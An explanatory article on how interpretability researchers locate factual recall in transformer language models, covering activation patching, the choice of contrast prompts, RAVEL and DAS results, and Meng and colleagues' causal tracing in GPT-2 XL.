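# Factual recall in language models: how contrast prompts isolate where stored facts are retrieved

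## What does it mean to ask where a language model retrieves a fact?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", most such models rank "Paris" first. The prompt doesn't contain that word, so the link between tower and city must come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training and fixed while the model runs. Researchers call this behaviour factual recall. Much work in interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, has gone into finding where in the network it happens. The main method is to run the model on a second prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", copy parts of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes.

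### From prompt to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that processes text in a stack of layers. A tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "Tower" is probably one token, while "Eiffel" may be several. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token and its place in the prompt. The embedding starts the residual stream at that position: a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describe each layer's update as a sum of three terms:

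$$h_{l,i} = h_{l-1,i} + m_{l,i} + a_{l,i}$$

Here $h_{l,i}$ stands for the residual stream at position $i$ once layer $l$ has added its output. The term $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, components that move information from earlier token positions to later ones. The term $m$ comes from the MLP layer, the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters that serves as the test subject in much of this literature, has 48 layers with 25 attention heads in each.

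After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position (here, at "in") by an unembedding matrix. The result is one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Attention heads cannot read from later positions, so the position of "Tower", the last subject token, receives nothing from the words "is in". Only the final position has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, and its logits alone determine the next token. Attention heads must therefore carry information about the Eiffel Tower from the subject to the final position, but it is unclear what that information is. The network could look up "Paris" at "Tower", before the relation has appeared in the text,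 and send the city to the final position. It could also send the landmark's identity and look up the city at the end, or do some of each.

### Facts as triples, and CounterFact

To study many facts at once, researchers need them in the same format. A fact triple provides this with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). The prompt expresses the subject and the relation, and the object counts as the correct completion.

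Meng and colleagues published a dataset of such facts, CounterFact, which later studies have used. It builds on ParaRel, an earlier collection of facts and paraphrased prompts, and has 21,919 records covering 20,391 subjects and 749 objects. Each record contains a subject, a template for its relation, a true object and a false one. In one record, the subject is Gazi University, the template is "The headquarters of {} is in", the true object is Ankara and the false object is Glasgow. The false object comes from other facts with the same relation, so it is of the right type. The record also has two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about other subjects with the same true object, here other organisations based in Ankara.

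CounterFact includes false objects because Meng and colleagues designed it to test the editing of facts. It tests whether a model edited to output "Glasgow" also does so when the prompt is paraphrased, and whether the model still outputs "Ankara" for neighbouring subjects. For experiments on recall, the useful part is the template, which makes it easy to write prompts that differ only in their subject. However, a given model may not be able to recall a fact just because the record is true. On a test set of 7,500 records, the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one 22.2 per cent of the time. Experimenters therefore have to select facts that the model completes correctly before they ask where the answer comes from.

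### Why reading an activation is not enough

An obvious first approach is to examine the model's activations, the values it computes with its weights on the way to its output. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from these activations, such as whether the landmark in the prompt is in France. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this method and its shortcomings.

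A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) write that a representation may contain information "by coincidence", and that it is hard to distinguish what the probe has learned from what the model had already learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

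In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) trained BERT, an earlier transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "plants" and "flowers". The answer depends on how the two words are related, and a "not" in the sentence reverses it. Probes could identify the relation between the words with high accuracy at 34 of the 36 places the team examined, so the probe results give almost no indication of where the model keeps the information it uses.

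So at one promising place in the model, they replaced the vector from one example with the vector from another, an operation they named an interchange intervention. They did this about seven million times, once for every pair of examples in their dataset, and checked whether the model's output changed exactly as it should if the swap had exchanged only the word relation. The test held throughout four subsets of the data, the largest with 98 of the 2,678 examples. Their search was greedy, and they note that larger subsets may exist. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) then set out the formal background, in which an intervention fixes chosen variables at chosen values and leaves every other equation of the model unchanged.

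Vig and colleagues arrived at much the same operation through causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that measures how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step. For example, a drug may cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, and the aspirin itself affects the disease. Vig and colleagues treated single neurons and attention heads as the intermediate step, like the aspirin. In their example, the model followed "The nurse said that" with "he" with a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" with 22.4 per cent; when "man" replaced "nurse", the figures were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent. To measure one neuron's contribution to this shift, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to its value under "man". The effects were concentrated; on one of their datasets, in the smallest standard version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much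 effect as intervening on all of them.

### Three runs, two directions

The general technique, now called activation patching, is to overwrite an activation in one run with the activation from another run and observe the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs, with the Eiffel Tower as the example.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its activations.
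2. In the contrast run, the model processes the contrast prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter records the output, which favours "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the contrast prompt again, but at one chosen place the experimenter overwrites the activation with the saved one from the clean run. All later layers compute as usual from the altered state.

If the third run produces "Paris", the patched activation carried information that matters to the answer. Here the contrast prompt swaps the subject, and both names must have the same number of tokens so that the positions line up. Meng and colleagues instead corrupted the subject with random noise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the activations on such a prompt also encode that the text is English and that the sentence states a location. Both runs share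 these features, so copying them should change little. Patching therefore detects only the information that differs between the prompts, and the choice of contrast prompt determines what that information is.

Each patched run tests one place, so experimenters usually repeat the patch across the model. For a seven-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, patching the residual stream after every layer at every position takes 336 runs. Some of the results can be predicted in advance. Restoring the embeddings of all the subject tokens turns the Colosseum prompt back into the Eiffel Tower prompt, and restoring the final position after the last layer directly restores the original prediction. The patches between these extremes are more informative because they show the last layer at which patching the subject still restores "Paris" and the first layer at which patching the final position does.

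The run described above uses a restoring patch, which copies an activation from the clean run into the contrast run to test whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back. A disrupting patch copies an activation from the contrast run into the clean run to test whether the activation it replaces is necessary for the answer. Papers call the first denoising and the second noising. Meng and colleagues used restoring patches. Vig and colleagues, who put values from "man" into a run on "nurse", in effect used disrupting ones.

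Restoring a component and disrupting it can lead to different conclusions about its role, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a thought experiment. Suppose that component C produces the right answer only if components A and B both supply the right input. Restoring A alone has no effect, because B still carries its value from the contrast run, but disrupting either one breaks the answer. Now suppose that C needs the right input from only one of them. Restoring A is enough to produce the right answer, but disrupting A has no effect, because B still supplies the right input. Real models contain such backup components, which take over part of a function when the usual component fails, so a component may have contributed to the answer even if disrupting it has no effect.

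A component can also be sufficient to restore an answer without being the only one the model needs. In their second example, an imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings the answer back because the saved output already reflects what the head copied, even though the head is just as necessary. A successful restoring patch therefore identifies a point that the information has passed through, but it may miss most of the route.

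### Measuring the effect of a patch

"The answer changes" is too coarse for most experiments, since a single component rarely decides the outcome. One measure is the probability of the correct answer, with the effect of a patch being P(Paris) in the patched run minus P(Paris) in the contrast run. The other common measure is the logit difference, the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Zhang and Nanda normalise it so that results from different prompts are comparable:

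$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{contrast}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{contrast}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. For example, if the logit difference is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the contrast run and +2 in the patched run, the effect is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. The value can fall below 0 if the patch pushes the answer further towards "Rome", or rise above 1 if the patched logit difference exceeds the clean one.

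The table adds a second, weaker patch, which is also invented. It shows the probability of "Paris", assuming for simplicity that "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers.

| Run | Logit difference | Normalised effect | Odds, Paris to Rome | P(Paris) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | −4 | 0 | 1 to 55 | 1.8% |
| Weaker patch | −2 | 0.25 | 1 to 7.4 | 11.9% |
| Stronger patch | +2 | 0.75 | 7.4 to 1 | 88.1% |
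| Clean | +4 | 1 | 55 to 1 | 98.2% |

The weaker patch recovers a quarter of the logit difference but only about a tenth of the lost probability. The same two-logit increase would have added 38 percentage points if it had started from a logit difference of −2. Components add to the residual stream, and logits are close to a linear function of that stream, so a component's measured effect on the logit difference is much the same whatever the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda give this as one reason for trusting the logit difference more than other measures. Zhang and Nanda recommend it because it allows finer control over what an experiment localises and can detect components that work against the correct answer. The logit difference is also unaffected by anything that raises the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" equally, such as a component that favours city names in general.

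The logit difference also has a weakness, because it can rise even when a patch retrieves nothing. In the invented example, a patch that only disrupts the contrast run, so that the model no longer favours either city, moves the logit difference from −4 to 0, which gives a normalised effect of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda advise also checking the scores of the individual answers and comparing several measures.

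### Three senses of "where"

Asking where a language model retrieves a fact can mean asking where in the network the answer can be read. One way to find this is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though the network stopped there. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) uses it to trace how models handle true and counterfactual statements. If "Paris" is the top prediction at the final position from, say, layer 35 onwards, the answer is by then in a form that the output stage can use. The lens doesn't show which component put it there, and the answer may have been present earlier in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

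"Where" can also mean the computation that adds the answer to the residual stream. Patching the whole stream cannot isolate this computation, because the stream is a running sum and a patch at layer 35 copies everything the earlier layers have added. Researchers therefore patch single terms of that sum, such as the output of one MLP layer or one attention head. The computation they find may happen at a different token position. For example, MLP layers at "Tower" could produce the city, and an attention head many layers later could move it to the end of the prompt.

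The remaining sense of the question concerns which weights hold the fact. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes localisation in a model's parameters from localisation in its activations. Meng and colleagues also treated storage in the weights as a separate question, and they approached it by editing the weights. Activation patching cannot answer this question directly, because the clean, contrast and patched runs all use the same weights and the experimenter changes only the inputs and activations. Any claim about storage therefore requires a further inference, which researchers dispute.

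## What does each choice of contrast prompt isolate?

Patching can miss a component that contributes a great deal to the answer, because it detects only what differs between the two prompts. Suppose an MLP layer adds the vector $m$ to the residual stream at the last subject token in the clean run and $m'$ in the contrast run. A disrupting patch on the layer's output then shifts the residual stream by $m' - m$. If the two vectors are equal, the shift is zero and the patch has no effect.

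Heimersheim and Nanda use the clean prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show how the contrast prompt determines what patching isolates. Patching in activations from the Italian version, "Il Colosseo è dentro", locates where the model represents the prompt's language, but the components that recall the city may be the same in both runs. Using "The Louvre is in" instead keeps the language fixed, so patching traces the landmark and the recall of facts about it. If one prompt ends with "in the city of" and the other with "in the country of", patching traces which attribute of the Colosseum the model has to supply.

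In another of their examples, the model completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Germany" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" with "America". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses any component that only signals that the answer is a country, because that signal is the same in both runs. A different metric would not help, because the patch replaces the signal with an identical copy, so even the probability of "Germany" would not change. Finding such a component requires a contrast prompt that changes the type of answer, such as "Angela Merkel is the daughter of", where the answer is a person's name.

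*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that locate computations in language models. It states that the contrast prompt "defines the task to a large extent". One of its tasks uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". If the contrast prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment studies how the model prefers "Mary" to a random name, not how it produces "Mary" at all. The benchmark therefore fixes the contrast for every example, so that all methods are tested on the same question.

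### Four kinds of contrast

The table sets out the main options for factual recall, with the Colosseum as the subject of the clean prompt.

| Contrast | What varies | What stays fixed | What a positive result means | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject swap, different answer ("The Louvre is in") | The landmark and everything linked to it, including the city | Template, relation, type of answer | The activation carries information that moves the answer between "Rome" and "Paris" | Whether that information is the city or the landmark's identity; any component that behaves the same for both |
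| Subject swap, same answer ("The Trevi Fountain is in") | The landmark | Template, relation, answer | "Rome" survives the patch, so the two activations are interchangeable for this question | That the activation carries the answer, since swapping an irrelevant activation also preserves "Rome" |
| Relation swap ("in the city of", "in the country of") | The attribute to supply, and with it the answer | The subject and all text before the relation | The activation carries information about which attribute to supply | Whether the model looks up the fact at the subject, if the relation comes later |
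| Language or wording swap ("Il Colosseo è dentro") | Language or phrasing | The landmark and the fact | The activation carries the language or the phrasing | Where the model retrieves the fact, if both versions use the same machinery |

Zhang and Nanda's PairedFacts dataset contains subject swaps that change the answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses swaps of the same kind, drawn from CounterFact, to train models to predict what a patch will do. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes same-answer swaps, comparing patches between cities that share a language with patches between cities that do not. Heimersheim and Nanda give example prompts for relation and language swaps but report no experiment on them, so the table's entries on what those results would mean are inferred from how the method works.

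In a relation swap, prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of" are identical up to the word "city" or "country". Attention heads cannot read from later positions, so every activation at "Colosseum" is the same in both runs, and patching there has no effect regardless of what the model computes at that position. Only patches from "city" or "country" onwards can have an effect, which makes the swap suitable for finding components that respond to the relation. This restriction does not apply if the template puts the relation first, as in "The city that contains the Colosseum is".

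A same-answer swap is of little use alone but works as a control. Suppose that activations from the Louvre prompt turn "Rome" into "Paris". Some of the effect might come from mixing activations from two different runs, which could disturb the model whatever the activations contain. If activations from the Trevi Fountain prompt leave "Rome" in place, this explanation becomes less likely. The control still doesn't show whether the patched activation holds the city or the landmark, because either would lead to the answer "Rome".

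### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest

A subject swap between the Colosseum and the Louvre changes the country, age and purpose as well as the city. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a smaller patch can change one attribute of an entity and leave the others alone. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For each city, it lists the country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude.

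A test begins with a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of". The experimenters also run the model on a text about Tokyo, which can be as simple as "Tokyo is a large city", and copy part of the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" to the last token of "Paris". If that part encodes only the continent, the model should now answer "Asia" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

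The difficulty lies in choosing which part to copy. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from earlier work, looks for a subspace, meaning a limited set of directions in the space of activations. If the rows of a matrix $W$ are $k$ such directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = (I - W^\top W)\,h + W^\top W\,h'$$

where $h$ comes from the Paris prompt and $h'$ from the Tokyo prompt. The result equals the Paris activation except along the $k$ directions, where it takes its values from Tokyo. DAS learns $W$ by training on many such patches, with Tokyo's value of the chosen attribute as the target. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version, MDAS, whose training also penalises changes to the other attributes.

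They score each method on two counts. Cause is the share of tests in which the chosen attribute takes the other entity's value, and Iso is the share in which the remaining attributes keep their own. The overall score is the average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

A patch with no effect would score close to 50, since its Iso would be near 100 and its Cause near 0, so 50 is the baseline for reading the results. The table gives the results, in per cent, for Llama2-7B on entities that were not used to train the methods. The two middle columns are about which country a city is in.

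| Method | Country changes (Cause) | Other attributes stay (Iso) | Overall score, all entity types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 58.6 | 36.3 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 70.0 | 40.4 | 48.6 |
| Learned mask over neurons | 70.6 | 44.8 | 52.2 |
| DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 56.5 |
| MDAS | 65.6 | 82.7 | 60.1 |

Copying the whole activation scored 40.5. Principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few active features, both scored below the no-effect figure. Both methods learn their directions or features without any information about attributes. For the language of a city, the autoencoder's features had close to no effect. They changed the language in only 5.0 per cent of tests and left the other attributes unchanged in 91.8 per cent.

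The rows for DAS and MDAS are the most informative about contrast prompts. A DAS patch, trained only to change the country, succeeded most of the time but usually changed other attributes too. An experimenter who had asked only about the country might have concluded that the subspace encodes just the country. Prompts about the other attributes show that it encodes much more. MDAS isolates the country better but changes it less reliably, and its overall scores of 60.1 on new entities and 65.6 on new prompt templates are still far from a clean separation.

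Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate. Country and language stayed entangled, as did latitude and longitude, while language and continent could be separated. All five methods that used attribute labels or target answers showed this pattern despite their different training objectives, so the entanglement probably comes from the model rather than from any one method. But some of it may not reflect how the model encodes facts. Most timezone labels begin with the name of a continent, as in "America/Chicago", so the timezone and continent answers share text. And if a patch changes Paris's country to Japan, a model that infers the continent from the country would change the continent too, and so fail the Iso test even if it encoded the two attributes separately. Huang and colleagues call such changes "seemingly unavoidable ripple effects".

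They also found that separation improves with depth. For the country subspace, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16 of 32. They patched only the last token of each name and note that attributes may be spread over several tokens or layers.

Later work has mostly used RAVEL to grade sparse autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025) includes it in a suite of tests and gives the example of making a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its language is French. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) uses it to check that a new training constraint leaves attributes about as well separated as before. On other tasks, Mueller and colleagues also found that DAS did best and that autoencoder features were no better than raw neurons.

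Li, Tan and colleagues trained an MDAS subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B and found that patches on unseen examples gave the expected result only 14.3 per cent of the time. They then patched pairs of cities in both directions and recorded which pairs worked. About 10 per cent did, and these clustered by language: patches among English-speaking cities, or among Spanish-speaking ones, succeeded about 98 per cent of the time, while patches across languages mostly failed. But between two English-speaking cities, the correct answer after the patch is still "English", so a patch that transfers nothing would also pass. The subspace was therefore reliable mainly for pairs where the answer did not need to change. Earlier RAVEL results for Llama2-7B were similarly poor, with MDAS changing a city's language in only 20.0 per cent of tests on new templates.

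### Building a usable pair

Equal token counts matter most when an experimenter patches every position in turn. If one landmark's name has three tokens and the other's has four, every later position shifts by one, and a patch at "is" would insert an activation from the end of a name. Mueller and colleagues avoid this in their task about Mary and John by using only names that are a single token in every model they test. Equal counts matter less for a patch at a single token. Huang and colleagues always copied from the last token of one name to the last token of another, so their names and prompts could differ in length.

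Using the same template for both prompts keeps the grammar and the relation fixed. For example, the prompts in each pair that Li, Guo and colleagues took from CounterFact share a relation but have different subjects and objects.

The model must also answer both prompts correctly. If it cannot complete the Louvre prompt with "Paris", the contrast run lacks the answer needed for comparison with "Rome", and a patch may fail because the model lacks the fact rather than because the experimenter patched the wrong part of the model. Mueller and colleagues discard every example in this part of their benchmark that the model gets wrong on either the original or the contrast prompt. Li, Tan and colleagues likewise keep only correct predictions, so that they do not mistake a model error for a failure of the interpretation.

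Finally, the two answers need different first tokens, because most experiments measure only the model's next-token prediction. "New York" and "New Delhi" probably both begin with the token "New", so the logit difference between them would be zero in every run, patched or not.

Li, Guo and colleagues meet this last requirement by listing the possible answers in the prompt. After "Rome is the capital of", they instruct the model to respond only with France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown". The contrast prompt is "Paris is the capital of", followed by the same instruction. Without the instruction, a model might continue both sentences with a word such as "the" or "a", so the next token would be the same even though the countries differ.

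Listing the answer options in the prompt makes recall harder to study, because the model can choose "Italy" from the list instead of producing it unaided. Some of the computation may then happen at the list's token positions. Both prompts contain the same options, but the options come after the subject, so their positions can receive information from it. The activation at "Italy" may therefore differ between the two runs, for instance by encoding that the word is the right choice after "Rome", and patching it could change the answer. Such a result would be better evidence of how the model selects an option than of how it retrieves the fact.

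### Which facts survive the filters

Each of these rules removes some kinds of facts more than others. RAVEL starts with 3,552 cities and 150 prompt templates. For Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues kept the 800 cities and 90 templates on which the model was most accurate, and it answered 97.1 per cent of the resulting prompts correctly. Over all five entity types, 2,800 of 6,828 entities remained. The results therefore describe recall for the entities and wordings on which the model is most accurate. The remaining cities are probably well-known ones that occur often in training text, and the model may not retrieve obscure facts in the same way.

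Pairing makes the selection stricter. If a model knows 60 per cent of the facts in a collection and an experimenter pairs the whole collection at random, the model answers both prompts correctly in only about 36 per cent of pairs. Requiring names of equal length and answers with different first tokens excludes more pairs, and the facts excluded vary between models because their tokenisers divide words differently.

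Discarding the questions a model gets wrong also complicates comparisons between models. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, Mueller and colleagues measured an accuracy of 79 per cent for Llama-3.1 8B and 59 per cent for Gemma-2 2B. Each model is therefore left with a different set of questions, and the smaller model's set probably has a larger share of easy ones. If patching then identifies different layers in the two models, the difference in questions may be part of the reason. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping only the questions that both models answer correctly, but this shrinks the sample further.

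Filtering for correct answers does not ensure that a model knows the facts, since it can reach a correct answer from a surface cue such as a name that sounds Swedish. Studies also differ in what they count as correct. For example, Huang and colleagues accepted any latitude within two degrees of the true one.

Li, Guo and colleagues also balanced their dataset to include about as many patches that changed the answer as patches that did not, because their models would otherwise have learned to predict "unchanged" nearly everywhere. They report that most patches left the answer unchanged before this adjustment. The proportion of changed answers in their dataset therefore results from the sampling and cannot be used to estimate how often a patch works.

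### Narrow contrasts for exploring, wide ones for confirming

How different the two prompts should be depends on the stage of the research. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which tests components one at a time to form a hypothesis, from confirmatory patching, which tests whether a proposed circuit (a set of components thought to account for the behaviour) is complete.

Narrow contrasts are recommended for exploration. If only the landmark changes, a positive result has fewer possible explanations than if the relation and the language change too. A narrow contrast also makes both directions of patching more useful, because it makes restoring patches more sensitive and disrupting patches less so. When the prompts differ in many ways, the contrast run lacks several things that the answer requires, so restoring one component seldom brings the answer back. In the disrupting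 direction, nearly any activation from a very different prompt damages something.

Confirming a circuit requires a wide set of contrast prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The experimenter replaces the activations of all components outside the circuit at once with activations from a contrast prompt, then checks whether the model still gives the right answer. Suppose a proposed circuit for "Angela Merkel is the leader of" leaves out the component that signals that the answer is a country. If the replacement activations come from the Biden prompt, this component still signals a country, so the model still answers "Germany" and the circuit appears complete. If they come from "Angela Merkel is the daughter of", the component may signal a person instead, and the resulting change in the answer shows that the circuit is missing something.

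For the same reason, testing a circuit on the kind of contrast used to find it is a weak check. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits scored better when the search had used contrast prompts rather than average activations. They had expected this, partly because the final evaluation also used contrast prompts.

An experiment by Li, Tan and colleagues shows how a restricted set of inputs can support a wrong hypothesis. They trained a small GPT-2 to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C", then patched a place that they provisionally took to hold the final truth value. The model gave the predicted answer about 78 per cent of the time. When they grouped the inputs by whether patches between them worked, the main group of successes consisted mostly of cases in which "A and B" was false. In those cases the whole statement is true exactly when C is true, so patching a place that holds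 only the value of C has the same effect as patching one that holds the final truth value. If they had used only those cases, the patches would have worked almost every time even though the hypothesis was wrong.

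## What does tracing with a noised subject find, and how widely does it hold?

Many later experiments on factual recall test a 2022 result from causal tracing, a method that uses noise instead of a contrast prompt. Meng and colleagues, who named the method, kept the words of the clean prompt but added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that GPT-2 XL could no longer identify the subject. They then restored clean activations and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back.

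### How causal tracing works

To collect facts that GPT-2 XL could recall, Meng and colleagues used it to continue prompts made from CounterFact, taking the most probable token at each step. They kept a text if the correct object appeared before any other capitalised word, cut it off just before the object, and drew 1,000 such texts at random. The correct token was therefore the most probable one in every prompt, but its average probability was only 27.0 per cent. The selection did not exclude prompts where surface cues could have led the model to the correct token.

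One prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the noised run, the experimenters add random noise only to the embeddings of "Space Needle". They draw the noise from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, and repeat the run with ten draws for each prompt. On average, the probability of the correct token falls to 8.47 per cent.

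A restoring patch then returns the residual stream at one position, after one layer, to its clean value, while the noise stays in place. Meng and colleagues define the total effect as the drop in the correct answer's probability when the noise is added, and an activation's indirect effect as the rise in that probability when the activation is restored. The total effect averages 18.6 percentage points over the 1,000 prompts.

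| Restored activation | Average gain, percentage points | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after layer 15, last subject token | 8.7 | 47% |
| About ten MLP layers around layer 17, last subject token | 6.6 | 35% |
| About ten attention layers, last subject token | 1.6 | 9% |
| About ten attention layers around layer 32, final position | 8.0 | 43% |

The shares overlap, because information from the subject's position reaches the final position through attention. The paper is inconsistent about the largest gain. Its main text gives 8.7 points for restoring the state at layer 15, but an appendix gives an average probability of 15.0 per cent after the same restoration, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points.

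Strong effects appear at the final position in the last layers, where they were expected, and at the last subject token in the middle layers, which Meng and colleagues call the early site and present as a discovery. Restoring just one of the model's hundreds of vectors there recovers nearly half of the lost probability, even though the embeddings of the whole name are still noised. The best layer varies between facts. When they chose the most effective state at the last subject token separately for each fact, the average probability rose to 19.5 per cent.

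The figures for MLP and attention layers need more caution. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored about ten neighbouring layers together, from four below the chosen layer to five above it. The 6.6 and 1.6 points are therefore effects of restoring groups of layers, and critics have questioned what restoring such groups measures. The comparison supports a larger role for MLP layers at the last subject token but doesn't single out any one layer.

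### Freezing the MLP layers

A restored state might already contain the information needed at the final position to produce the answer, or the MLP layers above it might have to process it first. Meng and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with a second experiment.

They first recorded the output of every MLP layer at the last subject token in the noised run. Then they restored the clean residual stream at that token after a chosen layer, as before, but fixed the MLP outputs there at their recorded values. The clean state still travelled up the residual stream, and attention heads could still read it, but it could not change the MLP outputs. Any loss of effect compared with the ordinary restoration must come from fixing those outputs.

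States from the lowest layers lost their effect under this treatment, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that MLP layers somewhere in the middle add information at the last subject token that the answer depends on. After that, the model can produce the answer without further MLP computation at that position. This is stronger evidence than restoring MLP windows alone provides, because it shows that the early states act through the MLP layers.

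Tracing with a noised subject does not show what the MLP layers add. They could retrieve "Seattle", or they could use the tokens "Space" and "Needle" to identify the subject as a particular tower, and a later component could then look up the city. In either case, freezing the MLP layers would cancel the effect of an early state.

Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment with attention frozen instead of the MLP layers and saw no similar transition. This control is probably insensitive to one important kind of attention. A head at "Needle" may collect information from "Space", but this run restores only the state at "Needle" and leaves "Space" noised. Since the head can collect little clean information from there, freezing its output at the noised value changes little, even if the head matters a lot in the clean run.

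### The three-part hypothesis

From these results, Meng and colleagues derived the localized factual association hypothesis, in which MLP modules in a range of middle layers recall a fact when the model processes the last token of the subject. In their account, each of these modules receives a vector that encodes the subject and outputs properties of the subject that the model has memorised. The outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt.

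"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also proposes that the order of the middle layers has no special significance, so any of their MLP layers could hold any fact equally well. Because this is a claim about weights, the paper tests it by editing a single MLP layer with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

The last subject token is the first position with access to the whole name, but it comes before the relation in most of the prompts. A model that looks up facts there would therefore have to retrieve several properties of the Space Needle and select the relevant one later.

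### Where the pattern fails in GPT-2 XL

Some facts do not follow the average pattern. Meng and colleagues show several exceptions, beginning with a comparison of two prompts about Microsoft products. For "NTFS", a file system named by its initials, the last letter is decisive, as the hypothesis predicts. For "Windows Media Player", restoring the end of the name has little effect, and the decisive token is "Windows". Information also appears to pass through attention at "Media".

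The model's prediction of where Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered likewise depends on "Mitsubishi" and not on "Electric", and its prediction of where Madame de Montesson died depends on "Madame". In one of these cases, restoring the state at the end of the name even lowered the probability of the correct answer.

In these exceptions, an early part of the name already points to the answer. "Windows" and "Mitsubishi" narrow down the company before the name ends, so the model doesn't need the last token. "Madame" suggests France whoever the person is, so the answer looks more like a guess from the title than recall of a biography. The paper also includes a low-confidence case in which no group of MLP layers within the name is decisive, and the word "performing" in the prompt seems to lead the model to guess that the subject plays the piano. The last subject token therefore describes the average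 in this sample well but is a poor guide to any particular fact. Meng and colleagues do not report how often the exceptions occur.

### Does the result depend on the noise?

The last subject token is also the last noised token, so its importance might be a by-product of where the noise ends. To check this, Meng and colleagues also noised the token after the subject. The effects shrank somewhat but still concentrated at the last subject token, with a large contribution from MLP layers. This rules out the simplest version of the objection.

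The experiments also varied the type of noise. One alternative matched the mean and covariance of real token embeddings, and another drew each number uniformly from a range of three standard deviations either way. Both produced total effects large enough for tracing, though smaller than in the main experiment. Noise with only one standard deviation hardly disturbed the answers, so there was too little lost probability for a restored state to recover. The pattern therefore holds for several kinds of noise if the noise is strong, but all of them replace the subject with something that is not a name.

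Meng and colleagues also compared causal tracing with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how sensitive the output is to each activation. On the same prompts, integrated gradients produced scattered maps that didn't single out the last subject token or the middle MLP layers. The researchers took this as evidence that causal tracing is more informative. But the disagreement could count equally against either method, since nobody knew independently where the model recalled these facts.

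### Other transformers

Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment on two open models from EleutherAI, GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters, 44 layers). They reused the GPT-2 XL prompts, dropped those for which the larger models predicted a different word, and adjusted the noise to the size of each model's embeddings. Both models showed the early site at the last subject token, with a large role for MLP layers. Two smaller versions of GPT-2, with 334 and 774 million parameters, showed the same pattern, although the layers with the strongest effects differed.

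In the larger models GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers at the last subject token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention weights may hold more of the facts in these models, or that because they have fewer layers, they may have to gather the parts of the name within a layer or two.

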